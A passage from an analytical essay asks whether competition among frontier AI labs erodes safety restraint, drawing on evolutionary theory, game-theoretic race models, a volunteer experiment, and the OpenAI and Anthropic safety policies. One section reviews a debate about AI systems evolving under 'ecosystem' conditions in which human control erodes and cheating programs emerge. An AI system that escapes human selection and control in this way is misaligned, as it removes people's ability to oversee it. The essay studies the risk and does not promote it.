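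Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version of the experiment, in which they removed agents and copied others at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs this was not statistically significant, but rewriting the instructions may by itself have favoured longer and better answers. Without the neutral version, one could have mistaken some of that drift for selection. The AI industry has no neutral version for comparison, and its history happens only once. Each token-charging market in the experiment also replaced about 50 agents, many more than the number of frontier labs that have ever existed.

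### Selection and adaptation among firms

Economists and sociologists were debating whether firms evolve long before AI labs became a concern. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. They may look wise, but they succeeded by luck, which Alchian describes as being adopted by the environment rather than adapting to it. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic pattern without knowing what any traveller was thinking.

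He applies this to a case where wages rise and every employer surveyed denies having changed the size of its workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The average firm therefore ends up using less labour, even though every employer told the truth. By the same reasoning, the industry's average restraint could be falling even if every lab head honestly denies that competition affects their lab's safety policy.

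Alchian thinks real firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, rather than acting at random, and that they sometimes innovate by copying it badly. He treats imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated routines, a firm's regular ways of doing things, as the counterpart of genes. Selection and deliberate change operate together in their models, because firms that earn enough keep their routines and grow, while firms that earn too little search for better ones.

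In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman argued that organisations find it hard to change their structure, so models of competition and selection might explain more than the assumption, common among researchers at the time, that organisations adapt to their surroundings. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, summarise the view that grew out of this work. On this view, an organisation is under strong pressure to stay as it is once founded, and a population of organisations changes mainly because new ones appear and old ones dissolve.

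The theory also explains why inertia should persist. Modern societies favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To do both, an organisation needs a structure that stays much the same from day to day, and such a structure resists change. Because roles and relationships settle over time, organisations become more inert as they age, and young ones fail more often.

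Singh and Lumsden find that most of the evidence supports the claim that young organisations fail at a higher rate than older ones, though the pattern varies between industries. But when they wrote, research on how existing organisations change was only beginning to appear, so the claim that replacement matters more than adaptation was still largely untested.

For AI, this theory suggests that adaptation may currently matter more than selection. Frontier labs are young, so their habits should be less fixed than those of older companies. A board can also rewrite a safety policy much more easily than it can change an organisation's structure. But a lab with hundreds of safety staff and years of published commitments may find it harder to abandon restraint in practice than to edit the policy.

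### Splitting a fall in restraint

Researchers can test this disagreement with the Price equation, which splits a change in average restraint into a selection term, for labs with different policies gaining or losing share, and a transmission term, for labs rewriting their own policies. Hannan and Freeman's view implies that the selection term should account for most of the change. If labs mostly adapt, the transmission term should.

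The example below uses invented numbers. Three labs make up an industry, and each has a restraint score from 0 to 1.

| | Share before | Share after | Restraint before | Restraint after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab X | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lab Y | 30% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lab Z | 20% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Average restraint, weighted by share, falls from 0.59 to 0.45. If all three labs had kept their policies, the shift in shares alone would have lowered it to 0.53, so selection accounts for −0.06. Lab X also cut its own restraint score by 0.2. It holds 40 per cent of the industry at the end of the year, so transmission accounts for 0.4 × −0.2 = −0.08. Lab X's policy change therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the total fall of 0.14.

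The split depends partly on a convention. Price's equation weights each lab's policy change by its later share. If we used the earlier share, lab X's change would account for −0.10 and selection for only −0.04. The results differ by 0.02 because lab X shrank and became less restrained in the same year. Both methods are valid, but researchers would have to use the same one to compare results.

A real study would have to define a restraint score, perhaps from testing times, delayed releases and refused contracts, and choose whether to measure a lab's share of customers, compute or something else. A lab's share of customers might rise while its share of the world's compute falls, and the two measures could then give selection terms with opposite signs.

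Even good measurements would not establish why some labs grew faster than others. In the example, the least restrained lab grew fastest and the most restrained grew slowest, but three labs would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

### Fear of falling behind

Defenders of the evolutionary view reply to the point about foresight that cultural evolution has always included directed change. Richerson and colleagues treat invention, teaching and the deliberate choice of whom to copy as evolutionary forces, and note that human innovations, unlike genetic mutations, are not necessarily random with respect to whether they help. The transmission term in the Price equation also covers planned changes.

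Selection may not require reproduction either. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to support the claim that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members only persist, without reproducing. If that is right, the lack of offspring does not rule out labs and nations as evolving populations, though it may limit how complex their adaptations can become.

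This reply makes the evolutionary view easier to defend but less informative. If every deliberate decision counts as evolution, calling the AI race evolutionary gives us no reason to expect restraint to fall. To predict whether it will, we need to know why the people in charge change their policies.

One likely reason is fear, since a lab that expects to lose customers may drop a safety test before it has lost any. Alchian observed that firms take drastic action to avoid impending failure, and the firms Nelson and Winter describe look for new routines while they are still in business. Competition can therefore reduce restraint without eliminating any labs.

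Suppose lab X had seen the danger early, cut its restraint from 0.8 to 0.2 in January, and so kept its 50 per cent share, and that the other labs' shares also stayed the same. Average restraint would have fallen from 0.59 to 0.29, about twice as far as before. The selection term would be zero because no lab gained or lost share, so anyone who looked only at that term would wrongly conclude that competition had done no harm.

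However, a large transmission term does not prove that fear was the cause. A lab may drop a test because the test never found anything, or because a new owner cares less about safety. Labs have rewritten their safety policies more than once, but a change of wording alone does not show why they did so. Better evidence would be a policy that cites rivals' conduct as grounds for relaxing a safeguard, or a pattern of safety cuts soon after rivals release new models. It would also help to know whether labs with a secure lead keep their safeguards longer.

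The fear could also be mistaken. If customers would have waited for lab X, it gave up its restraint unnecessarily, but safety suffers just as much. The right remedy depends on whether the fear is correct. If restrained labs really do lose ground, a government has to change the consequences of restraint. If they only expect to lose ground, reliable information about customers, or about how much testing rivals are doing, might be enough.

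### Breeders and ecosystems

A related dispute in 2026 concerned AI systems rather than labs. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two sets of conditions under which such systems could evolve. In "breeder" conditions, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In "ecosystem" conditions, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes. Experiments with self-copying programs suggest that ecosystems reliably produce cheats and parasites, even when the programs are very simple. Müller and colleagues think that current research is moving AI towards ecosystem conditions, and they want controls on replication before that happens.

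The distinction closely resembles the one between domesticated and feral AI, and the disagreement is mostly about how near the danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry examines one of their examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. The program keeps the versions of itself that do best on coding tests, but people chose the tests, so he considers this breeding.

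Müller and colleagues object that anyone can copy and modify an openly published model. They argue that selection by so many users and competitors is more like ecology than farming, and that markets may favour speed over safety. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, with no central plan, produced the breeds of dog, and their different tastes made the breeds more varied.

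The exchange continued in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk but points out that animal breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. However, a dog that bites in one home out of a hundred does limited damage, while a rare failure in a widely used AI system may do more. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot act on the distinction until someone defines measurable thresholds for when a system has become evolvable.

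Extending the distinction to labs is an inference, but it helps to show the limits of the sceptics' argument. Labs also have many breeders, including investors, customers and governments, so selection among them is far from blind. That offers little reassurance about restraint, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Boudry's dogs became gentle because their owners wanted gentle dogs, but if investors knowingly back whichever lab is fastest, restrained labs will lose ground.

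Richerson and colleagues describe policy as artificial selection that people use to avoid the worst effects of natural selection. A government could come closer to having a breeder's control over labs by licensing large training runs, since it could then decide which labs were allowed to grow and on what terms, but no one has that kind of authority over nations.

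## Whether game-theoretic race models already say all this

If the people who run labs and nations plan ahead, game theory may explain the AI race better than evolution does. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic models need only players who pursue their own interests, not populations, offspring or inheritance. If those models already predict when labs will give up restraint, multilevel selection may be an unnecessary complication.

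### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the game to which Harré added sanctions, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all of them lose if everyone defects. The two-bloc example contains one with four players in each bloc. With b at 0.6 and c at 0.2, a lab grows by these factors:

| Restrained labs among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
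| The lab is restrained | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| The lab is unrestrained | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

In every column, a lab gains 0.05 by dropping its restraint. The only Nash equilibrium, where no lab can do better by changing only its own choice, is for no lab to be restrained.

The *stag hunt* is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, though each can catch a hare alone. Cooperating is best if everyone else cooperates, and defecting is best otherwise. The example becomes a stag hunt if the labs get the benefit only when all four are restrained, because a single careless lab is enough to cause an accident. A restrained lab then grows by 1.4 if the other three are all restrained and by 0.8 otherwise, while an unrestrained lab always grows by 1.0. Universal restraint and universal racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the labs expect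 of each other. Restraint gives a lab higher expected growth if it thinks the chance that all three others will be restrained is more than one third. If the other labs choose independently and are equally likely to be restrained, that means a chance of more than about 69 per cent for each.

Trust isn't enough to prevent racing in the prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that is certain the others will show restraint still gains by racing. Someone has to change the payoffs with a fine or a subsidy. In the stag hunt, inspections that let each lab see what the others are doing might be enough to prevent racing.

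*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that a state would rather hold back if its rival did too. Whether a state has this preference depends on how bad its government thinks a loss of control would be, which is the main variable in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's model, two states each race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

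In a simplified version, C determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races against a pausing rival always finishes first. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. Racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If C is below about 2.3, that is more than 0.5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is higher, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does. But a state that pauses while its rival races still faces the 15 per cent risk and can't win, so racing remains the best response to racing, and the game is a stag hunt.

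The full model adds a gap in capability between the states, a prize for coming second, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It has two further outcomes. Both states may pause because neither sees anything worth gaining from a race, or the leader may pause while the state behind races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a joint pause more likely. But much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which only indirectly show what the two governments believe.

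### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the AI race, on which many later models build. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

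A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability s. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

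s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes things worse. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
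|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. But when skill and enmity both matter little, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams cut corners and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. With the importance of skill (μ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

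Low enmity roughly corresponds to relatedness in evolutionary theory, since a team with low enmity shares in its rival's success much as an animal gains when a relative reproduces. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging teams. But their teams make one decision in one race, and none of them grows, goes bankrupt or copies another. They come closest to describing a process when they suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

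### Races in which strategies spread

Game theory doesn't have to assume that players calculate. In *evolutionary game theory*, strategies spread because players copy successful ones or because the players using them multiply. John Maynard Smith and George Price, who devised the Price equation, founded the field in 1973 with a study of contests between animals. Han (2022) explains in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that a player's payoff serves as its fitness, which depends partly on how common each strategy is.

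*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to model an AI race. Pairs of labs from a population of 100 compete over a fixed number of development steps. A safe lab pays for precautions at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe lab pays nothing and moves at a speed s above 1, but if it is unsafe throughout, it loses everything with probability p. Both labs earn something at each step, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. An unsafe lab earns nothing at any step where its behaviour is detected. Labs then compare results and tend to copy more successful labs, with some mistakes.

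In a short race, the prize matters far more than anything else. Count it as 1 and look at earnings per unit of time. Two safe labs get 1/2 each. Two unsafe labs also split the prize, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each gets s(1 − p)/2. The labs are therefore better off if all of them are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one with the higher total when one adds its payoff against itself to its payoff against the other strategy. A safe lab gets 1/2 against another safe lab and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe lab gets s(1 − p) against a safe lab and half that against an unsafe one. Safety therefore tends to take over only when

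p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe labs are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and the labs earn more from it. Above 0.78, safe development spreads. Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone. In that range, unsafe development takes over even though all the labs would do better if all were safe.

With the same payoffs, an unsafe lab facing a safe one does better than a lab in a safe pair until p reaches 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 0.33 and 0.67, and a stag hunt above that. In the stag hunt, both labs being safe and both being unsafe are Nash equilibria, so equilibrium analysis alone can't predict which will occur. Copying favours the unsafe equilibrium until p reaches 0.78 and the safe one above that, so the evolutionary version helps predict the outcome.

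More competitors enlarge the dilemma zone. With five labs in each race, the lower threshold stays at 0.33, but the upper one rises to 0.94, because a single unsafe lab is enough to beat all the safe ones. Han and colleagues also tried a strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, but it did not change the thresholds in short races.

In a very long race, the earnings at each step matter more than the prize, and the risk of detection matters more than speed. Safety can then spread further than is good for the labs. With an even chance of detection at each step and the study's usual values for the other quantities, safe development spreads however low the risk of disaster, p, is. But when p is below one third, the labs would earn more on average if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, but they define social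 welfare as the labs' average payoff. They also tested a version in which a disaster hurts the safe competitor too. The thresholds for short races stayed the same, because a safe lab that is losing to an unsafe one has almost no payoff left to lose. Neither version includes people outside the race, so the result can't justify a risk that falls mainly on the public.

The later work that Han describes adds penalties. Punishing every unsafe lab reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone but also suppresses it where the labs would gain from it. Punishing only labs that break a voluntary commitment avoids most of this problem.

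*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models labs that compete only with their neighbours in a network. A grid in which each lab has four neighbours changes almost nothing. Unequal networks, in which a few labs have many connections and most have few, make unsafe development rarer under nearly all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected firms. But their networks have at least 100 members, and the frontier has only a handful of labs, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain.

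*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticises this line of research for focusing on races with a single winner and leaving out the society around the labs. Labs can set up joint safety tests or agree to share extraordinary profits, and either would shrink the gap between first and second place.

### Races in which labs respond to each other

Some of the newer models let labs watch each other and change speed. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their capabilities, while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits rise as its own capability grows and fall as its rival's grows.

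Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster at which an endless race would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, rising risk. If the effective hazard is lower than the extra profit growth the firms would get by racing together instead of pacing themselves to safety research, no stable equilibrium has them pacing forever. If it is higher than the extra growth one firm would get from racing if its rival's speed stayed fixed, endless racing is not an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, the firms may race or pace.

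In one of their numerical cases, these limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced themselves, slowing down to let safety research keep up. But if the leader slows down and its rival goes on racing, the leader's expected profits are 0.3396 on their scale, against 0.3448 if it had raced. The leader will slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same after catching up. One way to sustain this pattern is for each firm to threaten to race forever if the other breaks it.

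The threat works less well if labs hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a model and when its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the delay is short, because a long one lets a cheat build a lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that ignorance is safer, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can never respond to what they learn. Information can intensify a race by showing a leader how close its rival is, or sustain restraint by exposing cheats. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether labs have a way to retaliate.

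*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates two reasons why labs race. A lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and it wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

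Removing the contest for the prize closes more than nine tenths of that gap. The figure depends partly on removing the contest before the other cause. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's share is 44 per cent. These results are for a scenario, and several inputs come from judgement instead of data, but they suggest that the wish to come first could matter as much as indifference to shared danger. Within-group selection also works through relative success, so the two approaches look alike on this point.

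The model implies that if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In evolutionary terms, publishing would remove differences in fitness within the group. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

### Two routes to the same condition

For the two-bloc example, a game theorist would start with one lab's choice. A restrained lab in a bloc of four gets back b/4, or 0.15, and gives up 0.2, so it defects. In a bloc of n labs, restraint pays if

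b/n > c

Multilevel selection gives the condition F × b > c. If many labs are grouped at random into blocs of n, F averages 1/n, so the two conditions are the same.

This is because a restrained lab is itself one of the restrained labs in its bloc. If the other members are a random sample of the industry, restrained and unrestrained labs have equally restrained fellow members on average. The only difference is the lab's own contribution, which is what a self-interested lab counts.

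The two approaches also match in the stag hunt. A self-interested lab needs to be 69 per cent sure that each of its three neighbours will show restraint before it will do the same. If chance sorts a large population into blocs of four, selection has the same threshold: restraint spreads if more than 69 per cent of labs are already restrained, and declines otherwise. A convincing treaty could change what a lab believes about its neighbours in a day, whereas most labs would have to change their behaviour before selection favoured restraint.

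The match also fails when there are few labs. If chance sorts only eight labs into two blocs of four, F averages 1/7 instead of 1/4, and restraint spreads only if c is below about 0.086. If c is 0.1, a lab that cares about its own growth should be restrained, because it gets back 0.15. Yet restrained labs would on average grow 0.014 less than unrestrained ones and so lose share, because a lab's restraint also helps the other labs in its bloc, which are three of its seven competitors. So when c is between 0.086 and 0.15, selection among eight labs would eliminate restraint even though each lab has good reason to adopt it.

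### Group selection and kin selection

Biologists have a similar dispute about whether group selection is just kin selection in other words. Much of it has centred on an explicit two-level model that Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published in 2006. Individuals in the model live in groups, and those with higher payoffs reproduce more. A helper gives something up, and the other members of its group share the benefit. When a group outgrows its maximum size, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and one of the other groups disappears. Selfish members reproduce faster than helpers in the same group, while groups with more helpers grow faster and split more often. With weak selection and many large groups, helping spreads if

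benefit / cost > 1 + (group size / number of groups) + (migration rate / splitting rate)

With 100 groups of ten and no migration, selection favors helping only if the benefit is more than 1.1 times the cost. If migration is twice as likely as group splitting, the benefit has to be more than 3.1 times the cost. The formula is unreliable for two or three blocs, but the comparison is discouraging for AI, because having few groups and easy movement between them both make selection less likely to favor helping.

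Traulsen and Nowak presented this as a different process from kin selection. In *Group selection and kin selection*, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) then derived the same condition from kin selection theory. They replaced the two levels with relatedness, which measures how much more alike two members of a group are than two individuals from the whole population. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, migration and splitting are so rare that each group becomes uniform between these events, so relatedness reaches its maximum of 1. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that the two concepts describe one process, and that treating them as separate mechanisms would cause confusion.

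The derivation is convincing for this model, but it is less clear that such translations settle the wider dispute. Martins and Nomura point out that models with the same total change can still answer different questions. One can ask which things succeed or fail, which pass on their traits, which carry adaptations, and who benefits in the end. In an AI example, each question could have a different answer. Labs compete, staff carry testing routines from one lab to the next, a bloc may have an inspection system, and the public may benefit from it.

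A translation also inherits the assumptions of the original model. *The cancellation effect at the group level* notes that in existing models of group selection, every group competes equally with every other. Lehmann and colleagues make a related point about individuals, that competition for local resources can cancel some or all of the benefit neighbours get from helping each other. The same could happen to restrained labs that sell mainly in their own country, because they can't all take customers from each other.

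Kin selection and group selection both describe a process in which some types leave more copies than others. A lab that calculates its best move is following a different process, even if it arrives at the same condition. So even a perfect translation between kin selection and group selection would not settle how either relates to race models.

### Reasoning or copying

Even with the same payoffs, a forecast can reverse depending on how labs make decisions. The table shows the two-bloc example under three decision rules, first without a policy and then with a subsidy of 0.1 for restrained labs.

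| How labs decide | No policy | Subsidy of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best for its own growth | All drop restraint | All adopt restraint |
| None changes its policy | Restrained share falls to 32% after ten periods | Share peaks at about 55%, then falls |
| Each copies the fastest-growing lab | All drop restraint | All drop restraint |

With the subsidy, a lab that calculates its payoff would gain 0.15 from restraint and lose only 0.1, but a lab that copies others would still copy the unrestrained labs in bloc A, because they grow fastest. A government that assumed its labs were calculating would think the subsidy had solved the problem. If they were copying, the subsidy would have to be more than 0.2.

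Real labs probably do both. They employ people to work out the consequences of a delay, but where these are uncertain they may copy successful rivals, as Alchian thought firms do. Evolutionary game theory is useful here because it can include both kinds of behaviour. In Han and colleagues' model, labs copy successful strategies, one of which responds to a rival's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has people and language models play a similar race. In each round, unsafe development gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and the only drawback is a growing risk that the eventual winner will suffer a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) combines an experimental race with an evolutionary model.

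Most race models also keep the same players throughout. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, though it acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. Keeping the players fixed is reasonable for a race of a year or two between the United States and China. Over ten years, some labs may close or merge, new ones may appear, and investors will have decided which kinds of lab grow. A game-theoretic model treats a lab whose founders would never race, whatever the payoffs, as a player with unusual preferences, while a selection model can show that lab keeping its policy but mattering less every year.

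Game theorists can also model several levels, by making governments players alongside the labs. They then have to specify what each government wants and what it can do to its labs. The Price equation doesn't require this, but unlike a game-theoretic model, it can't show what a government would do next if its rival left a treaty.

The approaches therefore make some competing, testable predictions. If labs mainly reason about their rivals, restraint should change abruptly when expectations change, before anyone has gained or lost customers. Credible inspections might restore it within weeks, and news of a rival's secret model might end it just as fast. Labs with secure leads should be more cautious than labs in close races. If selection matters more, the fall in restraint should appear mainly in the selection term, and new labs should resemble the ones that grew fastest. The trend should also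 depend on how the restrained labs are grouped, which a model with a single pool of players leaves out.

The game-theoretic account seems more useful for the next year or two, because a few labs watch each other closely and can change their policies faster than their market shares change. Multilevel selection has more to add over a longer period, especially if investors and customers keep backing the fastest labs while the leaders of the other labs refuse to change.

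## Whether restraint costs labs ground

Almost every argument about the race depends on c, the growth that a lab loses by being restrained. In the two-bloc example, c was 0.2, an invented figure. For real labs it could be larger, close to zero, or even negative if restraint attracts enough customers and staff. The direct evidence is limited, mainly to one experiment in which volunteers played companies and a short record of what two labs have done.

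### A race between volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed the choices of 338 online volunteers, who played in pairs, each running an imaginary company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe development also paid better in each round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, and whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2.

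The winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in the three versions of the game. The table shows average earnings, in units, calculated from the researchers' formulas for players who never change their approach. The last row shows what the volunteers did.

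| Maximum risk of a setback | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe share of volunteers' choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent, the choice between these two approaches is a stag hunt. The volunteers still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

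Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a player's general appetite for risk might matter. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent version afterwards, and their main findings come from analyses they had not planned, so some could be due to chance.

The clearest of them concerns the rival's last move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, with the player's own last choice and position in the race held fixed. Part of this difference may reflect pairs that happened to include two reckless people. When the analysis gives each pair its own general level of recklessness, the estimate for players who had just been safe is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

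The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is even weaker. It was statistically significant in only one version of the main analysis, and there only in rounds after both players had been safe. Players who had just been unsafe were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again when they were ahead. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to another player's recklessness by being reckless themselves than that falling behind makes them reckless.

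The researchers also fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies. One is always safe and one is always unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one starts safe and the other starts unsafe. As in the evolutionary race models, players tend to adopt the strategies of those who earned more. Selection was very weak in the best fit to the data: a player adopts the strategy of someone 50 units richer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Much of the model's behaviour at that setting is noise. The experiment also gave volunteers no chance to adopt a higher earner's strategy, since each ran a single race.

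The rules also let unsafe players move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, so we would expect winners to have been unsafe more often than losers, as they were. We can learn something from this about how people behave once they believe that safety testing slows a lab, but not how much it slows a real one, if at all. In the terms of the Price equation, the volunteers' reactions are transmission, because players changed their own policies while nobody grew, shrank or went out of business.

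Other features of the game limit how far its results apply to labs. Every version had a rival, so the researchers could not compare racing with developing alone. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI accident could hurt people outside the race. Players also had no customers, staff or regulator who might have preferred the safer company.

### Two safety policies that refer to competitors

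Labs write down in advance how careful they intend to be, so readers can check whether they plan for careless rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. When it introduced the second version in April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

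Under the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In 2026, while publishing a separate document for new legal requirements, OpenAI said the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

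A policy that lets a lab relax a safeguard because of a rival's conduct seems to be strong evidence that labs expect to lose ground by being careful alone, though it could also have a purpose unrelated to market share. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help prevents less harm than before, and a lab that cared only about safety might reasonably spend its effort elsewhere. OpenAI's policy resembles the experiment's strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival, except that OpenAI promised not to copy the rival fully.

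The clause is a rule for changing safeguards and is not by itself evidence of selection or transmission. Transmission would begin only when OpenAI used the clause. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment, so outsiders should be able to see when that happens.

Anthropic went further and rewrote the policy itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original September 2023 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, this meant pausing development if the safeguards for the next level of capability weren't ready in time.

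Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, loosened that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts with recommendations for the whole industry and treats the company's own plans separately. It adds a safety roadmap, risk reports and rules for outside review of those reports. An appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" remains in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

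This change is transmission, but its direction is hard to determine. A promise to stop is about the most expensive form of restraint, so loosening it should lower Anthropic's restraint score. The reports and outside reviews should raise the score a little, since they take staff time and may embarrass the company. The net effect depends on how likely one thinks Anthropic was to keep the original promise once doing so became expensive.

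It is also unclear whether competition caused the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. A lab can also change a rule because it finds after two years that the rule has its safety staff working on the wrong things. But the appendix on competitors suggests that the drafters were at least thinking about rivals.

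The timing does rule out the possibility that Anthropic relaxed its policy because it had already lost customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that the company began 2026 with surging sales, several popular products and a large round of funding. If competition was behind the revision, Anthropic was acting on what it expected to happen, like the imaginary lab X, which cut its restraint in January and kept its whole share.

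### A customer that punished restraint

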